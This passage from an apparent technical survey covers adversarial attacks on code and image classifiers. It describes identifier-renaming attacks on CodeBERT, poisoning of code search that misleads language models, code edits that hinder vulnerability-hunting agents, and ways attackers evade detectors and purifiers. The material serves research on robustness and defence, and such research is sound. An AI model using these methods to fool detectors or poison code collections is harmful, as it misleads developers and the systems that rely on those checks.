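CodeBERT, fine-tuned for defect detection, correctly labelled this function defective. The attack then renamed both occurrences of nbits to mp3 and both occurrences of inverse to CPUArchState. It changed nothing else, and CodeBERT labelled the result clean.

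The defect is in the first line of the function's body, as the FFmpeg developer Nicolas George's correction shows (George (2013), in *lavc/avfft*). av_malloc leaves old data in the memory it reserves, so a failed set-up could lead the program to free an invalid address. George replaced it with av_mallocz, which fills the memory with zeros. Han and colleagues describe the defect as a possible dangling pointer, meaning that the function might return the address of memory it has already released. That cannot be right, because av_freep also sets the pointer to NULL, according to Docs.rs' *Function av_freep*. Renaming the two parameters does not affect the actual fault, so "defective" is still the correct label.

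The invalid free presumably happens inside ff_fft_init, whose code is not in the snippet. If so, the snippet did not contain enough information to identify the defect, and CodeBERT's original prediction must have relied on surface patterns. This would explain why two new names were enough to reverse it. The classifier's accuracy was only 61.9 per cent even on unmodified code.

### What changes when the input is code

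For code, the definition of an adversarial example has to list the permitted results instead of limiting ‖δ‖. An adversarial example for a program x with label y is a program x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ y and x′ ∈ S(x),

where S(x) is the set of programs that the attacker can produce from x with the permitted edits. The set consists of separate points, so an attacker cannot approach the classifier's boundary in small steps.

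The members of S(x) must also be working programs. In av_fft_init, an attacker who renames nbits in the parameter list must also rename it in the call, or the program will not compile. The new name cannot be inverse or s, which are taken, or int, which is a keyword. FFTContext, av_malloc, ff_fft_init and av_freep are defined in other files, and renaming av_fft_init would mean editing every caller. The attacker can therefore rename only nbits, inverse and s within this function.

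Finally, source code has no equivalent of ε, the bound on perturbation size. Han and colleagues, whose defence takes a vote over the classifier's predictions for copies of a program with randomly renamed identifiers, count the identifiers the attacker has changed. This count is easy to compute, but it treats changing `i` to `j` the same as changing `i` to `CPUArchState`, and it doesn't measure the size of other edits, such as a rewritten loop. For compiled programs, researchers count added bytes or instructions instead.

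The limit on pixel changes was meant to keep people from noticing an attack. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, which introduces the renaming attack ALERT, argues that new variable names should likewise look natural to a programmer. In its example, an earlier attack renames a variable called `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, whereas ALERT chooses `queue`. Human raters gave ALERT's programs an average of 3.95 out of 5 for naturalness, against 2.18 for the earlier attack's. Naturalness matters if a reviewer will read the code, but an attacker can use any names that compile if only a machine will scan the malicious program.

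### Searching through the possible edits

The functions in Han and colleagues' defect-detection data have 6.55 identifiers on average. Even if only five are replaced, an attacker with 10,000 candidate names for each has 10,000⁵ = 10²⁰ combinations to choose from. Trying them all at a thousand classifier runs per second would take about three billion years, so every practical attack searches only a small fraction of them.

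White-box attackers use gradients to shortlist names instead of trying every combination. They estimate the effect of changing each name separately, ignoring changes to the others, so they score 10,000 candidates for each of the five names, or 50,000 in all. After choosing new names, they recompute the gradients and repeat.

A black-box attacker can search for adversarial variable names by sampling. The Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM) picks a variable and a new name at random, runs the classifier on the renamed program, and decides whether to keep the change. It favours changes that lower the classifier's confidence in the correct label but can accept others, which helps it escape local optima.

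Greedy substitution is more systematic. The attacker first ranks the variables by importance. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) describes one version, in which the attacker replaces each name in turn with a marker for "unknown" and records how much the classifier's probabilities change. Starting with the most important variable, he then tries every candidate name and keeps the one that most lowers confidence in the correct label. ALERT works similarly, using a short list of candidates that CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT itself generates to fit the context. Greedy search can stall because some names work only in combination. When it does, ALERT switches to a genetic algorithm, which mixes and mutates whole sets of names. In vulnerability prediction with CodeBERT, ALERT succeeded on 53.6 per cent of programs and MHM on 35.7 per cent when both used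 the same candidates.

Tian and colleagues' attack, CODA, reduces the space in another way. It searches the training data for programs in the class the model rates second most likely, and borrows their loop styles and variable names. In one case, CodeBERT had labelled a sorting function "sort" with 96.5 per cent confidence. CODA changed the function's for loops to while loops and renamed a and n to t and len, copying a function that tests for palindromes. CodeBERT then labelled the sorting function "palindrome" with 90.9 per cent confidence.

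Han and colleagues ran these three attacks on undefended CodeBERT classifiers. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Defect detection | Clone detection |
|---|---|---|
| MHM, random renaming | 36.1 | 8.7 |
| ALERT, natural renaming | 46.8 | 17.7 |
| CODA, renaming and restructuring | 44.4 | 38.1 |

Restructuring gave no advantage in defect detection, but in clone detection CODA succeeded more than twice as often as ALERT. A defence for clone detectors tested only against renaming attacks may therefore look much stronger than it is.

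### When the label itself survives

Leaving a program's behaviour unchanged is supposed to keep its correct label the same, as a small perturbation budget is supposed to do for an image. This works when the label depends only on what the program does. For example, renaming variables does not change whether two functions do the same job or whether a function crashes on a given input.

Memory errors in C can depend on how the compiler lays out the program, so an edit that passes every ordinary test might still hide a crash. A careful tester therefore keeps an input that triggers the defect and reruns it on the edited program.

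Authorship attribution is different because it relies on style, which these edits change. Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, edited programs by 204 programmers, using a tree search to choose the sequence of edits. The accuracy of two attribution methods fell from over 88 per cent to 1 per cent, and the edits could also imitate a chosen programmer. Researchers count such an attack as successful when the model names someone other than the original author, as in *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (2020). But if the edits have removed every trace of the author's style, no classifier could do better than guess. The attack still makes attribution less reliable as evidence, but the error differs from labelling a panda a gibbon, because the altered image still shows a panda.

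In method naming, an edit that leaves a function's behaviour unchanged can still change the correct name. A function that multiplies width by height should probably be called area. If someone renames the parameters to price and quantity, the function computes the same product, but totalCost is now the better name, so it is reasonable for a model to change its prediction.

### Evidence from 2026

The most systematic comparison of model designs comes from compiled programs, where attackers edit machine instructions instead of source text. *Fool Me If You Can* (Uhm, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that decide whether two compiled functions match, using 9,565 variants of 620 programs made with eight kinds of edit. One edit rearranges blocks of instructions in memory and adjusts the jumps so that the blocks still run in the same order. It reduced the share of matching pairs recognised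 by BinShot, which takes the instructions as a sequence with no control-flow graph, from 97.2 to 3.6 per cent. Genius and Gemini, which use the control-flow graph, lost less than five percentage points.

The results reversed when the team flattened the control flow, which routes all the blocks through one central switch. Genius fell from 95.2 to 27.9 per cent, while BinShot remained comparatively robust. Robustness to one edit is therefore weak evidence of robustness to another.

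Uhm and colleagues also made BinShot match unrelated functions. They placed extra instructions at the start of a function, after a jump that always skips them, and chose each instruction greedily to increase the similarity to a target function. The attack succeeded in 61 to 98 per cent of cases with at most 20 added instructions, depending on the target, and in about 99 per cent or more with at most 100.

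An attacker can also target code search by planting code in the collection that others will search. In *Vulnerable Code Search*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) renamed identifiers in irrelevant functions so that the functions would match a chosen query. They chose the names using gradients from CodeT5+, a small open model, and favoured names close to the words of the query. For each query in a Python benchmark, they altered 10 per cent of the irrelevant functions. They then measured the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the right answer and is 100 per cent if the right answer always comes first. It fell from 74.1 to 1.8 per cent for CodeT5+ itself and from 87.1 to 9.5 per cent for Voyage-code-3, a closed commercial model that they had not queried when choosing the names.

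That test favoured the attacker because each query had its own poisoned collection. In a shared collection of 500 functions with 20 altered ones, one for each query, the score of another search model, OASIS, fell only from about 79 to 67 per cent, and the right answer was in its top five as often as before. The attack also affected general language models choosing a function from a list. When the team altered two wrong options, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on Python fell from 95 to 79 per cent.

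Edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged can also make agents solve fewer tasks, even though agents can search a repository and run programs. Mahmud and colleagues tested this with 54 repair tasks, four language models and two agent frameworks, applying three randomly chosen edits to each repository. The share of tasks solved fell by up to 6.7 percentage points, and the fall was statistically significant in 6 of 16 configurations. An attacker who searched for the most harmful edits could do more damage than these random ones did.

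Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*. In their study, the defender edits the code, hoping to slow down hostile agents that search it for weaknesses. They extracted 21 common kinds of change from the histories of real C and C++ projects, such as moving repeated code into a helper function. They applied these to vulnerable programs and asked agents to produce an input that triggers the vulnerability. To check that the edits preserved behaviour, they ran the projects' own tests, compared outputs on inputs from 48 hours of automated random testing, and confirmed that a known input still triggered the vulnerability.

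Across nine combinations of model and agent software, the average success rate fell from 32.8 per cent on the original code to 19.1 per cent after one natural edit. Six older, artificial edits, including renaming and dead code, reduced it only to 26.9 per cent. When GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, was told which edit the defender had used and could first rewrite the code, it regained 25.9 percentage points on the artificial edits but only 3.5 on the natural ones. Larger budgets did not close the gap between original and edited code. Success levelled off at 63.3 per cent on the original code with a budget of $2 per task, and at about 41.7 per cent on edited code with $4.

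These figures are probably somewhat inflated, because Zhu and colleagues chose tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved in their original form. If an agent's success depends partly on how the code happens to be written, almost any edit to the code in those tasks will tend to lower the success rate. Opposite edits, such as moving a helper function's code back to where it is used, also lowered success, which fits this explanation. Selection cannot explain the whole effect, because the artificial edits did less harm on the same tasks. Most of the reported rates are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about ten tasks with three runs each.

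### Four questions for each family of defences

Each of the six families of defence relies on properties of images that code may lack. Four questions help identify these properties.

1. Does the defence need gradients with respect to the input? For code, a defender can work with the token vectors, at the risk of guarding against changes that no program text could produce, or replace the gradient with a search over real edits.

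2. Does it need a distance? A certificate for code has to cover something countable, such as every renaming of up to two variables, and it then gives no protection against a rewritten loop.

3. Does it need a model of natural inputs? Some defences assume that adversarial inputs look unusual. This may work against names like CPUArchState in a Fourier transform, but ALERT chooses names that fit, and Zhu and colleagues' edits are ones that programmers make every day.

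4. Does it need labels that survive the edit? Training on edited programs, for instance, reuses the original labels. That is reasonable for defects and clones. In method naming, it could teach the model to answer area for a function that multiplies price by quantity.

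## Detecting adversarial inputs

A detector leaves the classifier alone and decides whether to trust each input. It computes a score and flags the input if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. An attack on the combined system succeeds only if the classifier gives a wrong label and the detector lets the input through. (MagNet and PixelDefend also contain detectors, but their main step is to rebuild the image.)

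A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean inputs. Defenders usually run the detector on clean inputs that weren't used to build it, and set the threshold so that it flags a fixed share of them, called the false-alarm rate, which is often 5 per cent. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUC, the probability that a random attacked input gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 50 per cent.

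When attacks are rare, a detector with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate flags mostly clean inputs. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack and the detector catches 95 per cent of attacks. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacks, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5 per cent of the 99,900 clean inputs, which is 4,995. Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged inputs are attacks, or 1.9 per cent. A software project that screened its code changes this way would investigate more than 50 harmless changes for every attack it caught. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent raises the share of attacks among flagged inputs to 8.7 per cent. The rate would have to be about 0.1 per cent for half the flagged inputs to be attacks.

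### What the detectors measure

The most direct approach is to train a second network on clean and attacked images. Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues attached such a detector to the inner layers of the classifier. It takes the activations there as input and outputs the probability that the image is adversarial. The natural threshold for flagging an image is 50 per cent, though the defender can change it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found that this detector caught 99 per cent of images made with simple attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. Against their own stronger attack, which did not take the detector into account, the best version they could train caught 81 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of 28 per cent.

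Kathrin Grosse and colleagues used a test that compares a batch of images known to be clean with a suspect batch. It computes the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance based on how similar images are within each batch compared with across the two. The tester then repeatedly shuffles the images between the batches and recomputes the distance. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give a distance as large as the original, the tester concludes that the batches differ. The test found no difference between clean images and Carlini and Wagner's adversarial ones, even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. A batch test would also be of limited use against an attacker who needs to get only one image through.

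Reuben Feinman and colleagues proposed two scores based on the classifier's own behaviour. One measures how close the image lies to the training images of the class t that the classifier assigned to it:

density(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) · Σ exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²), summed over every s in Xₜ.

Xₜ is the set of training images of class t, h is the output of the last hidden layer, and σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution falls with distance. The detector flags images whose density is below a threshold. This works to some extent on handwritten digits, but on CIFAR-10 the adversarial image had a higher density than the original 80 per cent of the time, so no threshold could separate them as intended.

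Feinman's other score measures uncertainty. The detector runs the classifier about 30 times, switching off different neurons at random each time, and adds up the variances of the class probabilities. If every run gives the same probabilities, the score is zero. If 29 runs give "cat" a probability of 1 and one run gives "dog" a probability of 1, the score is 0.064, which is above the threshold of 0.02 that Carlini and Wagner used for digits. At that threshold, the detector caught 96 per cent of simple attacks, with a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent.

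Feature squeezing, which Weilin Xu and colleagues published in 2018, compares the classifier's output on an image with its output on simplified copies, for example with fewer colour levels or light smoothing. Simplifying should destroy a finely tuned perturbation but leave the object recognisable, so a large difference between the outputs is suspicious. The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, or the largest such sum if there are several copies. If the classifier gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1 on the original but 0.2 and 0.8 on the copy, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, out of a maximum of 2. The defender again picks a threshold that few clean images exceed.

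Carlini and Wagner tested a simpler defence similar to feature squeezing, which blurs each image by averaging blocks of 3 by 3 pixels. Blurring undid 80 per cent of the attacks designed without it in mind. However, averaging amounts to one more layer at the front of the network, and when they attacked the network with that layer included, they needed no larger changes to the images than before. They did not test feature squeezing itself, which is harder to attack because the original and the squeezed copies must all get similar wrong answers, but an attacker can add each copy to the attack's objective in the same way.

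### Attacking the classifier and the detector together

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against three attackers. The first does not know a detector exists, the second knows everything about it, and the third knows its design but must train a copy on different data. The real test is the second attacker, who needs a single objective that covers both the classifier and the detector.

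For detectors that are themselves networks, they built a combined classifier G with one extra class, "adversarial". For the N ordinary classes, G uses the classifier's logits Z(x) unchanged. The logit of the extra class is

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ,

where n stands for the number of ordinary classes and D(x) is the detector's own logit, positive when it would flag the image. If the highest class logit is 10 and D(x) is 0.2, the extra class gets 12 and wins. If D(x) is −0.2, it gets 8 and loses. Any image that G assigns to an ordinary wrong class therefore fools the classifier and passes the detector, and the attacker can run a standard attack on G as though it were one network.

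The exact form of the loss matters because their attack minimises the size of the change plus a constant times the loss. If the loss varies over several orders of magnitude, no constant balances the two terms. This happened with the uncertainty score, which depends on probabilities instead of logits, and the detector still caught 60 per cent of the images from their first combined attack. They then fixed several random choices of neurons to switch off and looked for an image that all the resulting networks assigned to the same wrong class. Such an image also gets a low uncertainty score, and the new attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time.

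The table shows the average ℓ2 change that the fully informed attacker needed.

| Detector | Images | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class (Grosse) | Digits | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network on the image (Gong) | Digits | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network on inner layers (Metzen) | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Density in the last hidden layer (Feinman) | Digits | 2.05 | 3.81 |
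| Uncertainty (Feinman) | Digits | 2.05 | 3.68 |

People begin to notice the changes to the digits at a distortion of 3.81. On CIFAR-10, the uncertainty detector forced the attacker to make a change about five times larger, the best result in the study, but the change was still invisible. Carlini and Wagner regarded this as the only detector they had not completely broken. The detectors that were neural networks did worst, which is unsurprising because a second network is open to the same kind of attack as the first.

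An apparent property of adversarial examples can be an artifact of the dataset. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel found that adversarial digits had unusual coefficients on the later principal components, the directions in which clean images vary least. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in the digit dataset and slightly above zero after an attack. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. Even on digits, an attacker can evade the test by changing only the earlier components.

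### Why detection is almost as hard as classification

Detecting adversarial images is only slightly easier than classifying them correctly, although rejecting a suspicious image seems much simpler than labelling it. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, if computing time is ignored, the best possible detector can withstand perturbations at most twice as large as the best possible classifier can.

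A classifier paired with a detector is robust on an input x at distance ε if the pair accepts x and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x. From this pair, Tramèr builds an ordinary classifier that never rejects an input. Given a possibly altered input x̂, the new classifier works as follows.

1. If the detector accepts x̂, return its label.
2. Otherwise, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return that input's label.
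3. If there is none, return a random label.

This classifier is robust on x at distance ε/2. Suppose that the attacker has moved x to x̂, with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε/2. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is right, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may find some other input x′ first. But by the triangle inequality,

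d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

so x′ is also within ε of x. Since the detector accepts x′, its label must be correct.

This classifier needs no extra training data, but the search makes it far too slow to use on images. Tramèr argues that robust classifiers are scarce because of a lack of data rather than computation. A claim of 90 per cent robust detection at 8/255 should therefore be as surprising as a claim of 90 per cent robust classification at 4/255, where the best classifier he cites reached about 79 per cent.

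He applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier well beyond the state of the art. One had a claimed robust accuracy of 75 per cent on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with the same accuracy at 1.45. The best known result at that distance was 30 per cent. For feature squeezing, the implied accuracy was 67 per cent and the best known result was 54 per cent. This doesn't prove that any of these detectors fails, and someone might yet find a way to gain robustness by using more computing time. However, most of the 12 had only been tested against attacks that ignored the detector, which is a much simpler explanation for their results. The results for detectors with proofs fit the theorem closely. A certified classifier reached 39 per cent at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37 per cent at 8/255.

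The proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it also covers programs if the distance is the number of identifiers with different names. This distance obeys the inequality because any identifier whose name differs between x and x′ must also differ between x and x̂ or between x̂ and x′. A detector that withstands any four renamings therefore yields a classifier that withstands any two. For a function with six identifiers and 10,000 possible names for each, the search covers about 1.5 billion versions, which would take 17 days at a thousand runs per second. The list of names must include those in the original program, because the proof requires the search to include the original.

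Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an input whenever some other input within ε/2 gets a different label. The proof requires a point halfway between the original and the altered input, which always exists for images but may not for programs. For example, if two versions of a program differ in three names, no version is within one renaming of both.

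### Detectors in 2026

Recent detectors are more elaborate, and some inventors now test their own by attacking them directly. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network, the verifier, to correctly label images made to fool both networks. An image's detection score is one minus the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's label. Each class has its own threshold, set so that about 5 per cent of clean images score above it.

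On CIFAR-10, 57 per cent of successful attacks within 8/255 got past the verifier. Simpler detectors, which used the classifier's top probability, an energy score computed from its logits, or measurements of its hidden layers, missed between 97 and 100 per cent across three image sets when attacked in the same way. The verifier's advantage came from training on attacks, since 99.8 per cent got past it without that training. It is in effect a second, adversarially trained classifier that checks the first, so its partial success fits Tramèr's result.

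Even so, the verifier would be of little use when attacks are rare. With the false-alarm rate at 1 per cent, it caught 21.5 per cent of PGD attacks, so if one input in 1,000 were an attack, only about 2 per cent of flagged inputs would be attacks. It also let through 96 per cent of ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 3.0. That budget is well above the ℓ2 length of any change within 8/255, but the verifier was trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, and the result gives little reason to expect protection against other kinds.

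The same researchers also built a detector for CLIP-style models, which score how well an image matches a piece of text. The detector, described in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), compares each image with 70 general descriptions of things such as animals, vehicles and food. It reduces the matches to 43 numbers, including measures of how much the matches change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred, and a small network turns these numbers into a score. On CIFAR-10, the AUC against PGD was about 99 per cent in the standard test. In a separate comparison using attacks designed to account for the detector, its AUC was 82 per cent, compared with 68 to 74 per cent for four older methods.

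A detector that reads a classifier's hidden layers stops working when someone replaces the classifier. *GraphRectify* (2026), also by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, adapts the old detector to the new network. Under joint attacks that cut the classifier's accuracy to 9 per cent, the detector had an average AUC of 0.877 and correctly classified 71 per cent of inputs as clean or attacked.

Two things suggest that a stronger attack would do more damage. The attack always gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and evading the detector, and other weights might work better. The AUC was also lower under the one-step attack (0.836) than under 20 steps of PGD (0.874) or a 100-step attack (0.912). More steps should help the attacker, so this pattern resembles a warning sign of gradient masking. However, the attacks also differ in how often they fool the classifier, so their AUCs are not directly comparable.

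A detector can also look good because its threshold is badly set. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studied the reverse of the usual attack, in which an image changes so much that people can no longer recognise it but the classifier keeps its original label. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's hidden features lie from those of its class relative to their normal spread, flagged all such images on CIFAR-10 and 98 per cent of ordinary PGD examples. But when Borji added a small penalty for that distance to the reversed attack, detection fell from 100 per cent to zero, and the attack succeeded as often as before.

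One version of the detector, which estimated the spread separately for each class, flagged every adversarial image, however large the penalty, because its threshold was too low. Borji had set the threshold on the same clean images used to estimate the spread, and such images lie closer to the estimate than new ones do. On held-out clean images, the false-alarm rate was 77 per cent. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, a flag from this detector would raise the probability of an attack only from 0.10 to 0.13 per cent. With the threshold reset so that about 4 per cent of clean images exceeded it, the detector caught 95 per cent of the adversarial images made without regard to the detector and none of those made to evade it.

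### Detecting altered programs

The classifier under attack is a vulnerability detector, but "detector" in this section means a system that looks for signs that someone has edited a program to fool that classifier.

One sign of an adversarial input is a name that does not fit its context. A language model trained on code can estimate how likely each name is, given the rest of the program. A detector could hide each identifier in turn, compute the probability of the actual name, and use the lowest probability as its score. In av_fft_init, the attacker's name CPUArchState should get a very low probability. In 2020, Noam Yefet and colleagues compared several code defences, including a cruder version that removes the name least like the others in the program.

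The threshold is hard to set because honest programmers also choose odd names, and generated code contains many of them. In a function with six identifiers, the detector has six chances to raise a false alarm. To flag at most 5 per cent of clean functions of this size, it could flag only about 0.85 per cent of clean names, assuming the names are independent.

The renaming attack ALERT undermines such a test because it takes its candidate names from a code model, and a detector built on a similar model would tend to rate those names as likely. Using only natural names limits the attacker's choices, but ALERT still fooled Han and colleagues' undefended defect classifier on nearly half the programs.

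Another approach is to flag programs unlike those the classifier was trained on. Bui (2021), in *Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code*, does this with an energy score computed from the classifier's logits f₁, …, f_K:

E(x) = −log( exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K) ).

The full formula includes a temperature, set to 1 here. One large logit is enough to make the energy low. Logits of 12, 1 and 0 give an energy of about −12, while 2, 1 and 0 give about −2.4. The detector flags programs with high energy, on the assumption that an unfamiliar program will not receive a large logit for any class.

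Energy-bounded learning widens the gap during training. Alongside the labelled programs, the classifier trains on unlabelled programs from elsewhere, with an extra loss

mean of max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + mean of max(0, m_out − E(x_out))².

The first term penalises familiar programs whose energy is above m_in, and the second penalises unfamiliar ones whose energy is below m_out. For a gap to form, m_in has to be lower than m_out. (The values listed in the paper are the other way round, presumably by mistake.)

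Bui tested the detection of unfamiliar programs on a model that sorts C programs into 104 classes by the problem they solve. With the threshold set to catch 95 per cent of unfamiliar programs, detection based on the classifier's top probability also wrongly flagged 99.7 per cent of familiar ones. Using an ordinary classifier's energy score reduced this to 68.6 per cent, and energy-bounded training reduced it to zero. However, the unfamiliar programs used for training and testing came from the same collection, so the classifier may have learned to recognise that collection rather than unfamiliar code in general.

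A test on method naming gives a better idea of how many ordinary inputs a detector can flag. Bui set the threshold at −15.82, which maximised the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. At that threshold, the detector flagged 64 per cent of the ordinary test functions, which came from projects not used in training. The flags were informative, since the model's F1 score, which measures how well its names matched the real ones, was 74.4 per cent on the remaining functions, against 44.3 per cent when Bui removed the same share at random. But reviewing nearly two thirds of a project's functions by hand would hardly be practical.

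Energy-bounded training also made the classifiers somewhat more stable. Bui tested them with five behaviour-preserving edits, including renaming, loop conversion and adding an unused string. On average, the share of predictions that changed was about six percentage points lower with this training. For one model under renaming, it fell from 22.5 to 15.5 per cent. These figures cover only the classifier's labels and do not show whether the energy score flagged the edited programs.

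A good attack often lowers the energy even if the attacker doesn't aim to. To make the classifier confident of a wrong label, the attacker usually has to raise that label's logit, and a large logit means low energy. Natural names also help lower the energy because they keep the program close to familiar code. CODA goes further by borrowing names and loop styles from training programs of the wrong class.

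Bui's edits were fixed in advance, with new names drawn at random from the training vocabulary, so they are not an adaptive test of the energy score. It is unclear whether anyone has run such a test on a detector of out-of-context names. The attack would be simple. Greedy renaming already runs the classifier on every candidate name, so the attacker can also run the detector and discard any candidate it flags. This requires no gradient. If the detector flags only 5 per cent of ordinary programs, many natural names will probably remain.

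## Reconstructing the input before classifying it

A defender can try to repair a suspicious input instead of rejecting it. Input reconstruction puts a step g, often called a purifier, before an ordinary classifier f, so that the system outputs f(g(x)). The purifier should return something close to x that resembles f's training data. This assumes that an adversarial image lies slightly outside the range of natural images, and that the natural images nearest to it still show the right class. The method is practical because the defender doesn't have to retrain the classifier.

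### Autoencoders and MagNet

A denoising autoencoder is a network that learns to undo noise. In training, it receives images with random noise added and tries to return the clean originals, with the squared pixel error as its loss. The best possible answer under this loss is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by probability. In *PurSAMERE*, Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) use a standard formula for this average:

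E[X | y] = y + σ² · ∇ log p(y),

where X is the clean image, y is the noisy one, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the probability density of noisy images. The denoiser therefore moves each image uphill, towards more probable ones. Take a single pixel whose clean values follow a bell curve around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the noisy value is 0.7, the formula pulls it back to 0.66.

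Shixiang Gu and Luca Rigazio were among the first to try autoencoders against adversarial examples. One can train the autoencoder to reconstruct the original images from adversarial versions instead of noisy ones. But an autoencoder is itself a neural network, so an attacker who knows about it can treat the autoencoder g and the classifier f as one deeper network, f(g(x)), and run PGD on it.

Autoencoders can also be fragile themselves. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied masked autoencoders, which fill in hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. An image altered by AutoAttack looked almost identical to the original, but the network reconstructed it much less accurately because the perturbation had changed which visible patches the network relied on. The paper's purifier uses this weakness by adjusting the input until the disturbance shrinks.

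MagNet, from 2017, combines detection with reconstruction. Its detectors pass the image through an autoencoder and measure how far the reconstruction is from the image and how much the classifier's probabilities differ between the two. A large value of either suggests that the image is far from natural data, and MagNet rejects it. Some adversarial images are too close to natural data for the detectors to notice, so a second component, the reformer, passes every accepted image through an autoencoder and gives the classifier the result.

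This division of labour is sensible against an attacker who doesn't know about it. An informed attacker can look for a small perturbation that still fools the classifier after the reformer has processed the input, and the detectors tend to miss small perturbations. Later the same year, Carlini and Wagner fooled MagNet with changes only slightly larger than those needed to fool an undefended network.

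### PixelDefend

PixelDefend replaces the autoencoder with an explicit model of how probable an image is. The model, PixelCNN, predicts each pixel value from the values before it, and the product of these predictions is the probability of the whole image:

P(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Given a received image x, PixelDefend looks for the most probable image near it:

maximise P(x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε_defend.

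PixelDefend works through the pixel values in order. If a value is 120 and ε_defend is 16 brightness steps, it picks the most probable value from 104 to 136, given the values it has already cleaned. Without this limit on changes, the search would tend towards the same few highly probable images whatever the input. PixelDefend also compares the image's probability with those of the training images. If the probability is typical of them, it sets ε_defend to zero and changes nothing.

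If ε_defend is at least as large as the attacker's budget, the original image is among the candidates. But PixelDefend searches for the most probable candidate, which may not be the original and may keep part of the perturbation. PixelDefend lost most of its reported robustness in the 2018 re-evaluation by Athalye and colleagues.

### JPEG compression

Ordinary image compression is the purifier that needs the least computation. JPEG splits an image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a fixed step and rounds the result to a whole number. Lower quality settings use larger steps.

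Suppose a pattern has a strength of 43 and the step is 20. Dividing gives 2.15, which rounds to 2, so the pattern has a strength of 40 in the decompressed image. An attack that adds 5 raises the quotient to 2.4, which also rounds to 2, so compression erases the attack. But an attack that adds 8 raises the quotient to 2.55, which rounds to 3, and the decompressed strength is 60. Compression has turned a change of 8 into one of 20. An attacker who knows the rounding thresholds can choose changes that cross them.

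Chuan Guo and colleagues argued that JPEG compression was a very effective defence. Richard Shin and Dawn Song then bypassed it with a differentiable version of JPEG that gave them usable gradients. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on ImageNet photographs. With JPEG in front of a ResNet-50, robust accuracy was 5.19 per cent at a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 0.24 per cent at 8/255.

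Some neural compression methods did better. Those trained for realism generate plausible detail, such as leaf texture, to replace what compression discards. At 4/255, robust accuracy with one such method, CRDR, was 16.3 per cent on the low-realism setting and 34.5 per cent on the high-realism one. Another pair of methods, with similar designs but different training, scored 0.98 and 11.83 per cent. Räber and colleagues tried several adaptive attacks, including one that replaces the compressor with a trained imitation when computing gradients, and concluded that gradient masking was not the cause. However, their attacks normally ran for only 10 PGD steps, and longer attacks have broken other defences that survived 10 steps.

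### Purification by diffusion

A diffusion model generates images by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. DiffPure, which Weili Nie and colleagues published in 2022, uses such a model for purification. It adds noise to the received image up to a chosen step t*, and then runs the model back from t* to a clean image, which goes to the classifier. Leaving aside a rescaling that some models use, the noisy image is

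x_t* = x + δ + σ · z,

where δ is the attacker's perturbation, z is standard Gaussian noise and σ grows with t*. The defender has to choose σ, and there may be no good value.

Too little noise leaves the attack in place. Suppose an attack changes each of the 3,072 values in a small image by 8/255, or 0.031. Noise with σ = 0.15 is about five times larger than the attack at each pixel, but the attacker's changes work together. Their combined ℓ2 length is 1.74, while the noise along the same direction has a standard deviation of only 0.15, so the perturbation still stands out by nearly 12 standard deviations in that direction. Reducing this to one would require σ = 1.74, nearly twice the range from black to white, which would leave little of the picture visible.

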